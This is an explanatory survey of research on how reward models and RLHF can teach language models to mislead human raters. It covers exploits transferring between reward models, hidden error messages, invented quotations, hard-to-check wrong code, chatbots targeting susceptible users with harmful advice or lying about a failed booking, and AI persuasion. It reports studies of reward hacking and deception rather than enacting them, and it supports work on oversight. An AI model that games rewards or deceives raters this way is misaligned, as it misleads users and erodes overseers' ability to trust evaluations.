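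### Do exploits transfer between reward models?

Adversarial images often fool networks other than the one they were made for. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, images made for one network fooled others between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair. Some also fooled networks trained on entirely different images. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to networks picking up the same useful but fragile patterns when they learn from the same kind of data.

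Whether an exploit transfers between reward models can indicate where the error comes from. If it works on one reward model but fails on another trained with the same data and base model, it probably arose by chance in one training run. If it works on every reward model built on a particular base model, the cause probably lies in pretraining, the stage in which the base model learned to predict text. If it also works on reward models built on other base models, it may come from the preference data, and so perhaps from the raters.

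In an experiment of this kind, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of web text each one saw. They trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. One reward model then picked the best of several answers, and the others scored its pick. Reward models from the same pretrained copy also overrated the pick, while those from other copies scored it significantly lower. This difference remained with larger models.

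Pretraining leaves errors that the preference data do not remove. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on different base models kept value biases from those models even when trained on identical data. *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, whichever preference data they were trained on.

Other exploits did transfer between the pretrained copies. When Eisenstein and colleagues optimized a policy against the average score of five reward models from different copies, the lists, the long summaries and the copying all still appeared. Raters are a plausible source of the bias toward length, because the summaries they preferred were already slightly longer than the ones they rejected. But lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so the shared bias toward lists must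 have another source, perhaps the shared architecture, the common pool of web text or a subtler pattern in the preference data. Transfer between reward models alone is therefore not evidence that raters make the same mistake.

Strange exploits seem to transfer less. Bukharin and colleagues found a different weakness in each of their three reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Attacks on the first transferred weakly, and attacks did not transfer between the other two. However, their method looks for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it tends to miss exploits that work on both. The result therefore doesn't show that most weaknesses are specific to one model.

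Fluent bad answers don't fool all reward models equally either. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built 1,203 pairs of a sound answer and a flawed one, and tested eight reward models on a held-out set of 967. In the category where the flawed answer left out caveats that the sound one contained, the best reward model preferred the sound answer in 77% of pairs and the worst in 21%. In one group of legal and policy pairs, where the flawed answer relied on fake or unsupported authority, like the invented statute in the rental example, the figures ranged from 34% to 98%.

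Exploits appear to transfer more easily between AI judges. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack learned from one judge's scores that also raised the scores other judges gave. The judges were prompted language models rather than trained reward models, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models.

### Where the analogy predicts well and where it misleads

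As with adversarial examples, good performance on a benchmark offers little protection against a search, and averaging several models helps less than one might hope. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve digit classifiers, but images made to fool the whole group still produced an error rate of 91.1%. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models improved results but did not stop exploits that every model rewarded. The analogy also suggests that fixing one weakness may leave others open, and Tamber and colleagues found that training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against another.

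The comparison to a search for adversarial examples is misleading about what the failures look like. Someone who expects adversarial examples will watch for gibberish, but an ordinary training run is more likely to produce headings, lists and padding.

The more serious problem is that the definition of an adversarial example treats human judgment as correct. A slightly altered photograph of a dog counts as one because people can still see a dog. The definition therefore assumes that raters make no errors, as the gold-model experiments did. Bukharin and colleagues likewise counted a success only when people disagreed with the reward model. The answer with the fake statute would never count, because the reward model and the raters both score it highly.

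## How can training teach a model to mislead human raters?

In the rental example, raters approved the answer with the fake statute, and training made such answers more common. A rater with three minutes per answer will probably not look up a citation in the usual format.

Raters approve wrong answers when they lack time, information or skill. They may not have time to read the long document that a summary describes. They may not see which commands a coding assistant ran, or may know too little law to notice that a clause is void.

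Even fairly careful raters can shift a policy towards mistakes that are hard to find. Suppose a policy gives 100 wrong answers, 50 with a glaring mistake and 50 with a well-hidden one. The raters catch 90% of the glaring mistakes and 20% of the hidden ones, so they approve 5 answers with glaring mistakes and 40 with hidden ones. Training therefore reinforces 45 wrong answers, and 89% of them contain hidden mistakes. After enough training, the policy makes few mistakes that a rater would notice. This is partly because more answers are correct and partly because the remaining mistakes are harder to see, and the approval rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

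The approval rate can therefore rise in two ways. If $c$ is the share of answers that are correct, $a$ the share of correct answers that raters approve, and $w$ the share of wrong answers that they approve, then

$$\text{approval} = c\,a + (1-c)\,w$$

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is then 60%. The policy could raise it to 70% by answering correctly 75% of the time, or by keeping the same accuracy and getting raters to approve 60% of its wrong answers.

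Accuracy may be the easier way for the policy to raise approval on questions it can answer, but on questions beyond its ability, it can do so only by making its wrong answers more convincing. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one raises expected approval by $a - w$, the difference between the approval rates for correct and wrong answers. This gain shrinks as wrong answers become more convincing, falling from 0.4 to 0.2 in this example.

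A policy can learn to mislead raters without planning to deceive them, as long as it sometimes produces a misleading answer by chance and raters like that answer.

### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects while people judged video clips of its attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Adding thick white lines to the scene solved the problem by helping people judge depth.

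The robot's training followed a method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested on video games and simulated robots. People compared two clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and kept judging new clips as the policy changed.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, the policy then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley over and over. The policy was exploiting the reward model, and the team found that collecting new comparisons during training prevented such behavior. New clips of the robot hand, however, would have fooled raters just as the old ones had, so the raters needed a better view.

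The method allowed for human mistakes by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but the camera angle misled everyone in the same direction, so those mistakes did not cancel out.

The agents in this project began by moving at random. The agent controlling the hand probably had no idea that a person was behind the camera. One way of moving earned approval, so training made the agent repeat it.

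### A theory of raters who see only part of what happened

Coding assistants and other agents do much of their work out of sight, and their raters are in much the same position as the people who watched the robot. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does in such cases. Let $s$ be everything that happened and $o(s)$ the part that the rater saw. The rater considers each course of events $s'$ that could have produced this view, gives it a probability $B(s' \mid o(s))$, and judges by the average value:

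$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\; G(s')$$

Here $G$ is the true value of what happened and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is how good it looks, so $G_{\text{obs}} - G$ is the rater error. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, from which the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ perfectly. The theory therefore isolates rater error, while the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues isolated reward model error.

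In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant has to install two pieces of software on a user's computer. The second installation may fail, and the assistant can add a short instruction that discards any error messages. The rater sees only the log. If the log contains nothing about the second installation, the assistant may have skipped it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error.

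In an example with invented numbers, the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 points, skipping the installation 0, and a visible failure −5. A hidden failure is worth −9 because the user will have to track down the fault later. When the log is silent, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the silent log at −1.8 points.

| What the assistant does | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
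|---|---|---|
| Tries to install, shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries to install, hides errors | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.8 |

Training favors the policy in the second row, which hides errors. Showing errors would earn a higher reward only if the rater suspected that more than 56% of the logs without visible errors concealed a failure. Lang and colleagues varied how suspicious an artificial rater was in simulations, and the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the threshold they had calculated.

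Very suspicious raters cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the user prefers a short log. If the rater takes silence to mean that the assistant did nothing, training favors long, detailed logs that prove the work was done. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification* and call behavior like hiding the errors *deceptive inflation*.

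They prove that these are the only two ways in which this kind of training can go wrong in their model. The core of the argument is short. Write $J$ for a policy's average true value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for how good it looks on average, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the average amounts by which raters overestimate and underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

Suppose training produces a policy that looks better to raters than the best policy but is worse. Its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and its $J$ is lower, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. Either raters overestimate this policy more than the best one (deceptive inflation), or they underestimate it less in a way that leaves the user worse off (overjustification), or both. The theorem gives the direction of the failure, but not its size or how often real raters see too little to prevent it.

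"Deceptive" has a narrow meaning here. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explains that a model is deceptive if trial and error has led it to behavior that gives people worse beliefs and wins their approval. The definition deliberately ignores what goes on inside the model, so the model doesn't have to reason about anyone's mind. As a child, Emmons swept dirt under the couch when he had to clean the house, which is deceptive inflation. He compares overjustification to carrying a broom through the living room, past parents who are trying to watch television, in order to be seen working.

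The theory is simpler than real feedback in several respects. It has a single rater with fixed values, and what the rater sees depends only on what happened. Lang and colleagues leave out the possibility that an assistant lies when it reports on its own work. The rater also never learns what the policy tends to do. If the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, the gap between apparent and actual performance would average zero. In the example, a rater who knew that this assistant always tries the installation and hides its errors would conclude from a silent log that the installation had failed.

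Developers could sometimes correct the scores if they knew exactly what raters see and believe. When Lang and colleagues built this knowledge into the training, it found the truly best policy in three of four test cases, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the comparisons lacked the necessary information. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant discarded errors, so developers can't learn from any number of comparisons how much the rater would mind the discarded errors.

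### An experiment with human evaluators

Testing whether training makes wrong answers more convincing requires tasks with known solutions that raters cannot easily check. Wen and colleagues used two such tasks. In QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, the policy had to choose between two options and argue for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

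The team trained language models with 7 billion parameters, using three different rewards. For the questions, it used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For the programs, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so it rewarded the policy if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. It chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests of their own. The rule correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

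After the model was trained, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged answers to the questions. They had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

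Wen and colleagues found that approval rose in all three settings, while correctness hardly improved:

| Setting | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
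| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column compares the policy's wrong answers before and after training, using only problems it got wrong both times. In the second row, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

The evaluators didn't put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes for questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual evaluators, depending on the setting. However, only ten evaluators judged the programs, and the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.049$).

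The policies invented evidence even before training, but much of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence supported the chosen answer. For a question about what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained policy defended the wrong option with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, which convinced an evaluator. The arguments also became more consistent. An early one had defended one option at the start and the other at the end, which evaluators noticed at once. Other arguments after training contained subtle errors about cause and effect, or quoted real sentences from the passage selectively.

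Training changed the wrong programs in ways that got them past the evaluators' usual checks. Evaluators often looked first for code that would crash in unusual cases, and the trained policy wrote less of it. Its programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all of these tests, even though the evaluators wrote the tests only after training ended. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and the one written after training passed only 26.8%. The evaluators found the mistake in the first program but accepted the second as correct.

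The flaws in the reward seem to have been responsible, since policies from a control run with correct rewards misled evaluators far less.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this result may come from flaws in the setup. When they reran the question-answering code, the reward went up and accuracy went slightly down, as they expected from the original paper. But the trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" for some policies and "B" for others.

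Missing text appeared to be the cause. The training code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages and concluded that most questions were impossible to answer from the shortened ones. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument they were scoring, so they could not check quotations against the passage.

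This setup kept the policy from gaining approval through correct answers. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it. The policy could raise its score only by arguing more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setting that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a language model that can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. The reward rose again, but accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

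They also tested how much of the improvement came from restoring the missing text. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower than with the full passages, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages therefore explain much of the gain in accuracy, but the model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. This casts doubt on the critique's stronger claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern.

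The rerun covered only one of the three settings, and limited computing power kept the team from testing the changes separately. More importantly, it included no new study with human evaluators. The repaired policy still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those wrong answers were. A policy can become both more accurate and more misleading if it learns to answer the easier questions correctly and to argue well for its wrong answers to the rest.

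The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the 384-token limit, so the policy received them with the ends cut off. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of its effect.

Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long texts is common in training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They still describe the result as unintended deception, but accept that where to draw the line is debatable. The critics answer that judges in the earlier research cited as a precedent had other ways to check an argument. They also complain that the paper never mentioned these choices. That is slightly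 unfair, because an appendix does list the models' inputs and the passage is not among them, although few readers would have understood what this meant.

The critique does not invalidate the human measurements. Evaluators who had the passage, three minutes and a financial incentive to be right accepted many more of the model's wrong answers after its training. A policy optimized only for persuasiveness can therefore learn arguments that mislead people.

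The reply defends the setup as an imitation of hurried raters, but the human evaluators in the study could at least search the passage, while the reward model had nothing to search. The question experiment was therefore harsher than the situation it was meant to represent, and it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce the same result when the policy can find the truth and the reward model has some way to check it. The program experiment is now the better evidence, though it used ten evaluators and a hand-made reward.

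Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how strong the effect is in standard training on paid annotators' verdicts. Training would still resemble the original setup whenever a question is beyond the policy's ability and the raters cannot check the answer.

### Users who reveal that they are easy to influence

Paid annotators usually judge answers to prompts that someone else wrote, so the prompt gives a policy no information about the person who will rate its answer. The policy can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. Chatbot users reveal much more about themselves in conversation, so a policy can learn to treat different people differently.

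Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this possibility with users simulated by language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own conversations. Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played most of the users, and GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings in one of the four settings.

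The chatbot learned harmful behavior in every setting within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted support for taking drugs or for violence, and it agreed with even the most extreme views when users asked political questions. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the risks.

The remaining setting closely resembles the hidden error message example. Users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that was visible to the chatbot but not to them. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had worked.

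Every user in these first experiments rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues consider this unrealistic, especially for conversations that resemble therapy, so they repeated the therapy setting with only a small share of susceptible users. The background information about these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for going along with harmful wishes. The other users rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to treat the other 98% properly. The same thing happened when the background information distinguished the two groups in other ways, without saying outright that someone was gullible.

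A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose the 98% give a thumbs-up to 80% of sensible advice and 10% of harmful advice, while the susceptible 2% give a thumbs-up to 20% of sensible advice and 90% of harmful advice.

| Policy | Average share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful advice for susceptible users only | 80.2% |

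Giving harmful advice to everyone would sharply lower the average rating, so training would quickly remove the behavior. But a policy that can tell the two groups apart gains 1.4 points by misleading only the smaller group, and the majority's ratings don't discourage this.

The behavior is also hard to detect because average figures barely change when few users are susceptible. After training with 2% susceptible users, the chatbot scored no differently than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues also tried having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

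When the researchers let a trained chatbot write private reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it sometimes described manipulating the user for the user's own benefit. This may not be evidence of a plan, because the chatbot had not written such reasoning during training. Williams and colleagues also caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. They suggest that the chatbot may have carried over the justifications it had learned to give users.

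These experiments show that a simple training method can teach a model to find and target a small group of users if those users reward harmful answers and can be recognized from the conversation. Williams and colleagues built both conditions into their simulation. It is still unclear how many real people would reward a chatbot for harmful encouragement, or how clearly their messages would identify them. The researchers ran no trial with real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult, but OpenAI did use ratings from real users to train its April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

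## Can a model learn to persuade people with no person in the training loop?

Training against a fixed reward model resembles a search for adversarial examples, but it can apparently also teach persuasion. In the rental example, no rater saw the policy's answers during training. The policy learned to cite a fake statute because the reward model scored such answers highly, and the reward model did so because raters had approved them. Wen and colleagues found something similar, since their evaluators first saw the trained policy's answers after training had ended.

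A policy can learn to persuade people without a person in the training loop only if it exploits a mistake that the reward model and the raters share. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a policy happens to find three tricks that don't improve its answers.

| Trick | Change in human verdict | Change in reward model's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing a fake statute | +0.3 | +0.3 | The policy learns it, and it works on people |
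| Repeating a stock phrase | 0 | +0.4 | The policy learns it, but people see through it |
| Burying a mistake in a footnote | +0.3 | 0 | It would work on people, but the policy doesn't learn it |

The third row shows that a reward model that copies the raters imperfectly can protect people, but only by accident. If the developers retrain it on new judgments of answers with such footnotes, it may learn to reward the footnotes too.

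### Which mistakes does a reward model copy?

Raters' random mistakes mostly cancel out, but a reward model learns a mistake that many raters make in the same situation, because nothing in the training data distinguishes it from a preference. If 70% of raters choose an answer that cites a fake statute over an equally good answer that doesn't, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward model scores the first answer 0.85 points higher, just as it would be if those raters had a good reason for their choice.

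Real reward models copy raters' judgments less accurately than this. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model with 435 million parameters, trained on 160,800 public comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26% of those pairs, the model still scored the rejected answer above the one the rater chose.

Some of that disagreement may come from careless or ambiguous labels. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge which answers were helpful and harmless. Its judgments matched the raters' on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the raters both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed both times. This doesn't prove the raters wrong, since the two models could share a mistake, but it is what one would expect if the reward model had not learned some of the raters'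 odd choices.

The same reward model scored eloquent answers 0.81 points higher than comparable answers without eloquence. This bonus was larger, at 1.40 points, before the model was trained on any of the raters' comparisons. A bias in a reward model is therefore weak evidence that the raters in its latest dataset have the same bias.

### An adversary that practiced on a model of people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a psychology experiment that tested whether strategies found by searching against a model of human behavior also work on people. The experiment used a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two squares and sees a smiley face after a winning choice. Before each choice, an adversary decides which squares will win. It must assign exactly 25 wins to each square over the game, and it tries to make the player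 choose one of them, the target, as often as possible.

The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict people's choices, using games that 484 people had played without an adversary. They froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against it, much as developers train a policy against a fixed reward model. Then 157 new people played against the adversary.

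The network chose the target square 76.4% of the time, and people chose it 70%. Both squares had the same number of wins, so 50% would have shown no bias toward either. About three quarters of the adversary's effect on the network (20 of 26.4 percentage points above 50%) carried over to people. The rest may reflect errors in how the network copied people, or differences between the two groups of players, which Dezfouli and colleagues consider possible.

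The adversary learned to place wins on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's wins when the player was unlikely to notice them. It learned this without being explicitly given the fact that people judge the squares only by the wins they see.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. This adversary made Q-learning choose the target 73.4% of the time, but made the network that imitated people choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained against that network did even worse against Q-learning, at 55.2%. The two opponents had mostly different weaknesses, so using Q-learning as a stand-in for people would have taught the adversary little about them.

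The method also worked in two other games. In one, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it raised the average number of errors over 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7. In the other, people could invest money with the adversary, which decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings paid back generously at first and much less later, while one trained to equalize earnings reduced the gap between the players' earnings.

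These games are far simpler than judging a chatbot's answer. The researchers kept the networks that imitated people small because they worried that the adversary would push a network into situations its data did not cover, where it would predict people poorly. This is the same problem as the failure on unfamiliar answers. A stronger search may raise the score against the copy while a shrinking share of the gain carries over to people.

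### A reward model for changing minds

The closest experiment with language models comes from political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 UK adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for it. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

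For part of this work, researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations. It learned to predict how much a person would change their mind, based on the conversation so far. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted 12 possible replies at each turn (20 in the last study), and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

This is best-of-n sampling. No person compared the drafts, and the chatbot's weights did not change. The optimization was mild, because picking the best of 12 drafts adds only about 1.6 nats of KL divergence per reply.

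| Chatbots | Persuasion added by the reward model's choice |
|---|---|
| Two open Llama models, second study | +2.32 points |
| Commercial models, second study | −0.08 points (no clear effect) |
| Commercial models, third study | +0.80 points |
| Commercial models, weighted average of both studies | +0.63 points |

The total effect of the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Training the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

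Hackenburg and colleagues suspect the gain was smaller for commercial models because those models' drafts resembled one another, so the reward model had less to choose from. They also think their method understates what a reward model could do, because all the drafts at a given turn followed the same instructions about how to persuade. Drafts that used different strategies would have been more varied.

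The reward model also made the Llama chatbots slightly less accurate. Their conversations contained 1.15 more checkable claims on average, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. Chatbots seem to have persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, and the false claims don't seem to have added to the effect. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Across the experiments, conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

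People apparently do little to filter out false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The chatbots changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's impression that their partner had lied or made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The researchers only prompted these chatbots and used no reward model, so the study doesn't show what a model would learn from training against a copy of people. But such a copy could inherit this weakness, because a reward model that learned to predict these changes of opinion would have little basis for scoring a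 false claim lower than a true one.

However, a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, since some participants may have heard a good argument for the first time. The 2025 experiments show that a reward model can pick replies that change the opinions of people who weren't in its training data, but they don't measure whether those opinions got better or worse. The drop in accuracy is a sign of harm, though it was small for this method. The reward model was also built to find persuasive replies, whereas an ordinary reward model predicts which answers people prefer.

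In the same work, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they believed to be the same size. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. The difference presumably comes from OpenAI's later commercial training, but the researchers could not observe it, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a reward model, user feedback or something else caused the change.

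### Errors shared by accident

The stand-ins in these experiments learned from human behavior, but a search can sometimes find human weaknesses even with models that nobody fitted to human mistakes. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs until ten image classifiers mistook, for example, a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. The classifiers had learned to name the objects in ordinary photographs, and the researchers added a layer to each that blurred the outer parts of the picture, as the human eye does.

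They then showed the photographs to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each. The alterations were visible, but someone with unlimited time could usually still tell what the photographs showed. To check whether the alterations merely made the photographs harder to see, they also added the same patterns upside down. People made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but only barely so for spiders and snakes. In another test, neither of the two permitted answers was correct. For example, people might see an airplane altered to look like a dog to the classifiers and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the alteration's intended answer more often than chance would predict.

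Not everyone accepts that this makes people vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that no true adversarial examples for human vision are known, and that people only make mistakes on images that are hard, ambiguous or visual illusions. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that patterns made with neural networks do shift human perception, but affect machines far more. Much of this dispute is about what counts as an adversarial example. Under any definition, the experiment still shows that a search involving only machines can find changes that alter a hurried person's judgment. But its participants had 70 milliseconds and a rater might have three minutes, so it provides little evidence about how often this would happen with written answers.

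Using ten classifiers at once may have been important. In an informal check on a single cat picture, Elsayed and colleagues found that the altered cat looked less like a dog when they used fewer classifiers. A pattern that fools many different models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them.

By the same reasoning, averaging several reward models can leave developers with errors that are mostly shared with the raters. Suppose each reward model's error has a part shared with the raters, with variance 0.25, and a private part, with variance 1. If all parts are independent and normally distributed, selecting for high scores raises each part in proportion to its variance. Averaging ten reward models reduces the variance of the private part to 0.1 but leaves that of the shared part at 0.25.

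| Reward models averaged | Share of a high score due to true quality | Share of the overestimate that raters would share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 20% |
| 10 | 74% | 71% |

(The first column of percentages assumes that true quality has a variance of 1.) Averaging is still worth doing, because a much larger share of a high score now reflects quality. But most of the remaining overestimate comes from errors that people make too, so new judgments from raters would reveal less of it. This prediction comes from invented numbers, and the image experiments give it only some indirect support.

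### When the raters are right and the reward model still learns a bias

In the rental example, the reward model learned the raters' mistake, but it can also learn a bias from raters who make no mistake. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies cases where a policy's biased answers are also its better-written ones. Raters choose these answers for their quality, but the comparison data records only which answer they chose, not why. The reward model can then learn to reward the bias along with the quality.

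"Alignment tampering" refers to the policy's influence on the comparisons used to train it. This can happen even if the policy does not detect that it is in training, so the tampering need not be sabotage.

For their main experiment, Hahm and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each prompt in place of human raters, and the best and worst formed a comparison. Only the better answer mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of these comparisons, and only the worse one did in 0.12%. A survey with human raters gave similar figures, 36.05% and 1.31%.

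When two answers had similar content and differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave the answer with the word a higher score in 76.9% of such pairs. This is a reward-model error, because the rankings were reasonable and the reward model still acquired a bias that GPT-4.1 did not have.

Optimization made the bias much stronger. The share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100% under reinforcement learning and also reached 100% under direct preference optimization. Picking the best of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. GPT-4.1 also rated the answers as improving, so a developer who watched only the approval rate would have missed the bias.

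Part of this increase did not depend on a biased reward model. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models that gave slightly lower scores to answers containing the word "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. Best-of-n sampling still favored answers with the word, because the better answers happened to include it. A perfectly accurate judge of quality would have chosen the same answers, so the problem in this case lay in the answers the policy generated.

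To isolate the reward model's contribution, the researchers used a biased reward model to train two language models that lacked the artificial link between "AI" and quality. Mentions of "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These increases are much smaller, but they show that a policy can pick up a bias from a reward model even if its own answers didn't create it.

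When biased answers were only slightly better than unbiased ones, the share of selected answers that mentioned "AI" still rose from 11.0% to 33.2% with best-of-16 sampling. It did not rise when the two kinds of answers were about equally good. In a separate test, Hahm and colleagues mixed biased comparisons into an ordinary dataset, and a 5% share was enough to produce the effect.

They built the link between bias and quality into their policy and leave open whether standard training would create such a link by itself. Some such links seem plausible. For instance, if a policy learned its best technical answers from company websites, its most competent answers might also be its most promotional.

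Hahm and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling amplified sexist and populist claims and the promotion of brands such as Coca-Cola and Nike. In such cases, the type of error depends on the developer's standard. Suppose a rater must choose between a well-written answer that recommends a soft drink for no good reason and a clumsy but honest one. Picking the well-written answer is right if the developer considers the advertisement a minor flaw. If the developer considers it unacceptable, the rater has made an error, and the reward model reproduces it accurately.

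The type of failure therefore depends on whose error the answer exploits, not on the type of evaluator used in training. A policy trained only against a neural network can learn to persuade people, and a reward model trained on correct human verdicts can learn a bias that no rater has. If new raters working under the same conditions would also overrate the answer, the policy has found a way to persuade people, even if only a neural network has scored it.

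## Which predictions from economics apply to a reward model, and which to a human rater?

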